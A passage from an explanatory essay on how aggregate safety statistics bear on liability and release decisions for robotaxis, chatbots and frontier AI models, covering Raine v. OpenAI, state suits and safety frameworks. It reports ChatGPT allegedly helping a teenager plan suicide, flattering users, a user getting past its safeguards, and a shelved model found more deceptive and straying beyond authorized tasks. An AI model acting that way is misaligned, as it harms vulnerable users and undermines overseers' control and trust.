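Rachlinski and Wistrich think the judges they studied were biased, and the damages experiment is their best evidence. Compensation for pain and suffering should depend on the injury, which was the same whoever was driving. A dislike of corporations can't easily explain the result, because a taxi company was the defendant in both versions. MacCoun's *Differential Treatment of Corporate Defendants by Juries* reports that jurors in other mock trials have treated corporations more harshly than individuals. Some judges may have assumed that the self-driving taxi hit the pedestrian harder because it did not brake, but both versions described her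 injuries identically.

The difference in fault is easier to defend. A human driver dazzled by glare has had a moment of bad luck, but glare that blinds one taxi's sensors will probably blind those of every similar taxi in the fleet. Engineers also had time to test for it. Rachlinski and Wistrich accept that judges might reasonably treat the two failures differently.

It can also be reasonable to expect more of a machine with better abilities. Marchant and Bazzi note that a human driver would probably not have seen Elaine Herzberg in time on an unlit road. Uber's test car reportedly detected her six seconds before the crash, long enough to stop, but the company had disabled its automatic braking. A juror who blamed Uber more than they would have blamed an ordinary driver would be responding to those facts.

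People can remain biased even when they respond to some of the relevant facts. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) reports two studies in which people took the difficulty of the situation into account when assigning blame, but still blamed automated cars more than human drivers.

Some public opposition is about accountability rather than the size of the risk. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) quotes people who object that nobody will face consequences when a robotaxi hurts someone. One wrote, "At least a drunk driver will be charged with a crime." The comments don't show how common this objection is. A lower crash rate wouldn't answer it, because someone could accept every figure Waymo publishes and still want a person or company to be accountable for each injury.

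None of these experiments shows whether the aggregate defense should succeed. Jurors who reject it may be ignoring good evidence, or they may have noticed that the fleet's record doesn't show why this taxi failed to brake. Rachlinski and Wistrich recommend that judges explain in writing why they treat an automated car differently, which might expose reasons the judges can't defend. Juries don't write opinions, but a court can sometimes try fault and damages separately, and a jury deciding only damages may not need to know whether a person or a computer was driving.

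## Chatbots, frontier models and the decision to deploy

A robotaxi company can compare its injury crashes with those of human drivers. A chatbot maker has no comparable figure, because people use the product for everything from homework to medical advice, and a harmful conversation is much harder to recognize than a crash. Statistics therefore play a smaller part in lawsuits over chatbots than in those over cars. They matter more when a company decides whether to release a new model, which it usually compares with other AI models.

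### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They alleged wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, their complaint called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and alleged that ChatGPT helped him plan his suicide even after OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide. The law firm Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI* highlights the allegation that OpenAI already had the technology to detect such a crisis and intervene but did not use it. If so, using that technology was an untaken precaution, much like the toy taxi's braking fix.

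In its court filing, OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to Futurism. The filing also said that he had shown significant risk factors for self-harm for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that his full chat history showed it had not caused his death, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

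None of these arguments uses a population figure. Like Tesla's point that George McGee was pressing the accelerator, they concern what one user did.

One of OpenAI's arguments partly resembles the aggregate defense. *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan* reports the company's statement that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months. This figure counts good responses to one person. It is relevant to whether OpenAI had built any safeguards and may affect how a jury sees the company. But if ChatGPT also helped him plan his death, the referrals don't excuse that.

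According to the complaint, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times. That count has a similar weakness, because a message urging someone to call a suicide hotline is also a mention of suicide. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the court can read what ChatGPT said and doesn't need either total.

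### Eight states sue

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their state courts. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They allege that it can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage people to hurt themselves or others. The states sued under consumer protection law because they say OpenAI misled people about these risks.

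OpenAI's public reply came closer to the aggregate defense than its filing in *Raine* did. "While no system can be perfect," the company said, it had built protections for young people "that many other AI products lack", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The first part is a premise of the aggregate defense, that no reasonable design can prevent every injury. The second compares OpenAI with its competitors, as Tesla did for itself in *Benavides*. The statement included no rate of harm or human benchmark.

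Population figures should matter more in these suits than in *Raine*. A state that accuses a company of misleading millions of consumers is making a claim about the product in general, and a good overall record would be some evidence that the company's safety claims were true. The states also want court orders that would change how ChatGPT works for everybody, and a judge would want to know whom such an order would help and hurt. However, a safety claim can be accurate for most adults and still mislead the parents of a vulnerable teenager.

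Private plaintiffs have filed dozens of other suits. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three of them, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

### How many users are in crisis?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) bears directly on these cases because it estimates the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of a mental health crisis in a given week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the percentages into numbers of people, using a figure of about 800 million weekly users at the time. The last column applies the same percentages to a billion users.

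| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Of 800 million | Of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07 percent | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15 percent | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15 percent | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

The rows can't be added together, because one person can show several signs. The figures are also very uncertain. Suppose that 1,500 of every million users are planning suicide, and that OpenAI's software catches 90 percent of them. The reported share will be 0.23 percent if the software also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everybody else, and 0.33 percent if it wrongly flags 0.2 percent. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change the numbers a lot.

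More importantly, these are estimates of how many people are in distress, and most of them would probably have been in distress without ChatGPT. Calculating a harm rate would also require knowing how often ChatGPT responds badly and how often a bad response makes things worse. OpenAI reported that its updated model, GPT-5, behaved as intended in 91 percent of a set of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9 percent can't be applied to the 1.2 million people to estimate how many ChatGPT fails each week.

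OpenAI also said the update had cut undesirable responses about suicide by an estimated 65 percent in real use, but it didn't give the earlier rate. A cut of that size could take the rate from 20 percent to 7 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent. The first product would still give undesirable responses 20 times as often as the second. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that this kind of opacity at AI companies makes it hard to verify safety claims or establish liability.

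The 65 percent figure may be more useful to plaintiffs than to OpenAI, because it compares the product with a safer version of itself. A court might admit it only to show that a safer design was feasible, as Judge Bloom allowed with Tesla's recall.

An average over all conversations can also hide the danger to the people who use a chatbot most. If ChatGPT gave a harmful answer in 1 percent of sensitive exchanges, and each exchange were independent, somebody who had 100 such exchanges would have a 63 percent chance of receiving at least one harmful answer. Exchanges within a long conversation probably aren't independent. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that it was working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations. In October 2025 it reported over 95 percent reliability in a new set of difficult long conversations. For a case like Adam Raine's, long conversations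 with a teenager in crisis are a much better reference class than all ChatGPT conversations.

### Compared with whom?

A robotaxi ride usually replaces a ride with a human driver, but it is much less clear what a chatbot replaces when someone in distress writes to it at two in the morning.

| Human benchmark | Why it might be right | Why it might be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A therapist | The user is asking for the kind of help a therapist gives | Many users have no therapist and would not have called one |
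| A search engine | It is the other software people would ask | It doesn't build a relationship with the user over months |
| A friend | The conversation often resembles one with a friend | A friend can come over or call the user's parents |
| No help at all | Some users would have told nobody | Others stop confiding in people because they have the chatbot |

The choice of benchmark largely determines how good the chatbot looks, and the plaintiff's description of the conduct may settle that choice. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT designed the schedule she used to reduce her anti-seizure medication before she died. They say it was in effect practicing medicine without a license, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. Under that description the natural benchmark is a doctor, and showing that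 ChatGPT's advice was better than a search engine's would not help OpenAI much.

Even a benchmark of trained professionals would be somewhat imprecise. When OpenAI had clinicians rate ChatGPT's responses as desirable or undesirable, they agreed with one another 71 to 77 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance.

The evidence on average benefit is encouraging but narrow. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Those who used it for four weeks improved considerably more than those on a waiting list, but people on the waiting list received no new help, which is the easiest benchmark to beat. Researchers also monitored the conversations and stepped in when someone seemed to be at risk,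 which nobody does for most users of a general chatbot.

In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week experiment in which 981 people used ChatGPT. Participants who used it more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The experiment was also far too small to measure an effect on suicide.

### Could a population rate help with causation?

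Causation is much harder to prove in a case like *Raine* than in a crash, because the person who died acted himself and may have been at risk already. Population rates could matter here in a way they don't for a taxi whose log shows the impact. In suits over drugs and chemicals, some American courts let a plaintiff rely on a study which shows that exposure more than doubled the risk of the injury. If *RR* is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among similar unexposed people, the share of injuries in the exposed group that the exposure caused is roughly

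(*RR* − 1) ÷ *RR*

A relative risk of 2 implies a 50 percent probability that the exposure caused the plaintiff's harm, which explains the courts' threshold. At a relative risk of 1.25, the probability is only 20 percent, so a plaintiff would need other evidence.

The formula assumes that the exposure never prevents the injury, but a chatbot might well prevent some suicides. Suppose that among a large group of vulnerable people, 100 would die in a year without a chatbot. The chatbot prevents 30 of those deaths and causes 10 others, so 80 people die. The relative risk is 0.8, which a company could present as proof that its product causes no deaths, even though it caused one in eight of them. The lower death rate would be an excellent reason to keep the chatbot available, but it would not justify dismissing the claims of the ten families, whom transcripts could help to identify.

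### Marginal risk and release decisions

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general AI systems at a given time, also have to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. In making that decision, they worry less about single conversations than about severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. These risks have no useful human benchmark, so companies often consider marginal risk, the risk a new model adds beyond what people, tools and other models already pose. Withholding a new model may protect nobody if anyone can already download one that gives the same dangerous help.

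OpenAI wrote this reasoning into the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. If another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements, but only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would first have to confirm rigorously that such a release had happened. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

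Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a similar clause in the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a competitor's conduct already posed a serious risk, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry. Google DeepMind was less specific in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, where it wrote that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless other developers adopt them too. All three companies revise these documents often, so a clause from 2025 may no longer apply.

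Marginal reasoning is sensible for a single decision, but the risks compound over many. If each new model raises the existing risk by 5 percent, every company can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet after 20 releases the risk will be about 2.7 times the original. OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the other developer slows this process but doesn't stop it if the other developer keeps becoming less protective.

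The marginal-risk argument also shares a weakness with the aggregate defense. A company that shows its model adds little to the danger has not explained why it left out a cheap safeguard. The model could be no more dangerous than its competitors and still be more dangerous than it needed to be, like the taxis in the toy example without the braking fix.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses a narrower comparison, between a new model and a reference model on a particular severe risk. A company that signs the code can treat the new model as similarly safe to, or safer than, the reference model if it meets certain conditions. The new model must not raise materially different scenarios for that risk or score higher on relevant capability tests, and the company must know of no other difference that would make it more dangerous. The reference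 model must normally have gone through a full assessment. A company that meets these conditions can skip some of the scrutiny the code otherwise requires, including evaluation by independent external evaluators.

This comparison with a reference model is made one risk at a time, so a developer can't offset a new model's extra help with biological weapons by pointing to fewer errors in medical advice. It therefore avoids the objection that people who benefit from a system can't waive the claims of those it harms. The reference model must itself have been assessed, so a company also can't easily drift toward danger by comparing each model with its predecessor.

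### Does the reasoning about cars carry over?

A safety record describes past models, and AI companies replace their models often. In OpenAI's mental health tests, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 27 percent of a set of difficult conversations. An updated version, released under the same name about two months later, did so in 92 percent. If each had handled half the conversations, the average would have been about 60 percent, far from the rate of either version. The next version could also be worse. Waymo has a milder form of the same problem, as its August 2025 software showed with school buses.

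Copies of a model can also fail together. If a million copies each have a one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure on any day, and the failures are independent, about one copy fails each day, and people can investigate the failure and compensate the victim. If every copy fails under the same rare condition, all million fail at once, on average once every 2,700 years. The average failure rate is the same in both cases. Real systems fall between these extremes, but shared weights and updates push them toward the second. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days because it had made the model excessively flattering to everyone who used it.

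Some users deliberately try to make a chatbot misbehave, a problem that road conditions don't pose for a car. The Raines allege in their complaint that Adam got around ChatGPT's safeguards, and people who want help with an attack have stronger reasons to search for a method that works. Once one of them finds it, thousands of others can copy it. A low rate of harm among ordinary users is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is safe with determined ones. Ordinary users also change their behavior as they come to trust a model more and give it more to do. An AI agent that can send emails and run programs can cause harm that the same model could only describe in a chat.

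The biggest difference with frontier models is that the most serious possible harm may never have happened. The 3/*n* bound shows how little a clean record can prove about that harm. Three years without a catastrophe are compatible with an average of one a year. Counting conversations instead of years makes the record look longer but doesn't help much. A billion conversations without a catastrophe give an upper bound of three per billion, which would still allow three catastrophes a week at a service that handles a billion conversations a week. Nobody thinks the risk is that high, but the reasons come from tests, safeguards and knowledge of how the models work, and very little from the clean record.

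Suppose a system saves 1,000 lives every year and has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing 10 million deaths. On average, it would cause 10,000 deaths a year, ten times the number it prevents. But it has a 99 percent chance of getting through its first decade without a catastrophe. If it does, its maker could truthfully say that it had saved 10,000 people and harmed nobody. A risk balance calculated from that record would be positive, even though the system's expected deaths exceed the lives it saves.

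### The cost of withholding a model

The best case against caution rests on the same kind of arithmetic. Delay also has victims, as Kalra and Groves argued about cars, but its victims are harder to see than those of a release. If the system in the example saves 1,000 lives a year, holding it back for three months of testing means that 250 people die whom it would have saved. A company that delays every model until nobody can imagine a disaster will let many people die of things its models could have helped with.

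Whether the delay is worth it depends on the chance of catastrophe. If three months of testing would halve a one-in-1,000 annual risk, the company gives up 250 lives and saves an expected 5,000 a year afterwards. If the annual risk is one in 10 million, the same testing saves an expected half a life a year, and the delay is a bad mistake. The record looks the same in both cases, so citing the benefits can't settle a disagreement about the probability.

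Withholding a new model also often deprives users of less than it first appears, because they can keep using the previous model and lose only the improvement. A company can release a model to a limited group, or remove one dangerous ability, and keep most of the benefit.

OpenAI made such a decision in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at the company, said the model had not met OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so users waited only about a month longer for an improvement.

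In this decision, OpenAI did not let the product's general usefulness outweigh specific failures. ChatGPT's record with earlier models couldn't have resolved the problem, because the tests had found it in this model. Waymo similarly recalled its cars over failures around school buses while still citing its low injury rate. But NHTSA had already opened an investigation when Waymo acted, whereas OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself. A company under more commercial pressure could set an easier standard.

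### The SAFE AI Act draft

A bill in Congress would take some of that discretion away. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released draft text of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Jacobs's office adds in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that violations would carry civil penalties and that states could adopt stronger protections.

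The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues call this ambitious and don't mention any need to prove carelessness. If no proof is needed, the rule is close to strict liability, and the aggregate defense would fail. A developer whose AI agent broke into another company's computers would then have to pay for the damage, even if its agents did so less often than human employees.

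The words "third parties" may limit the rule considerably. Adam Raine was using ChatGPT himself, so the rule might not help his parents. The family of someone attacked by a ChatGPT user would be third parties, but they would have to show that the model had acted against the victim, and a court might find that only the user had. The rule seems to fit AI agents much better than chatbots. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan has separately proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for outsiders to sue a developer.

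Liability also works poorly for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion releases a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $500 million, so it has no financial reason to spend $1 billion to remove the risk. This is a strong argument for the draft's other half, the power to block a release.

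The draft bill would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after enactment, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. It has one Republican sponsor and has not become law. No general federal law in the United States currently requires a developer to show that a frontier model is safe before releasing it.
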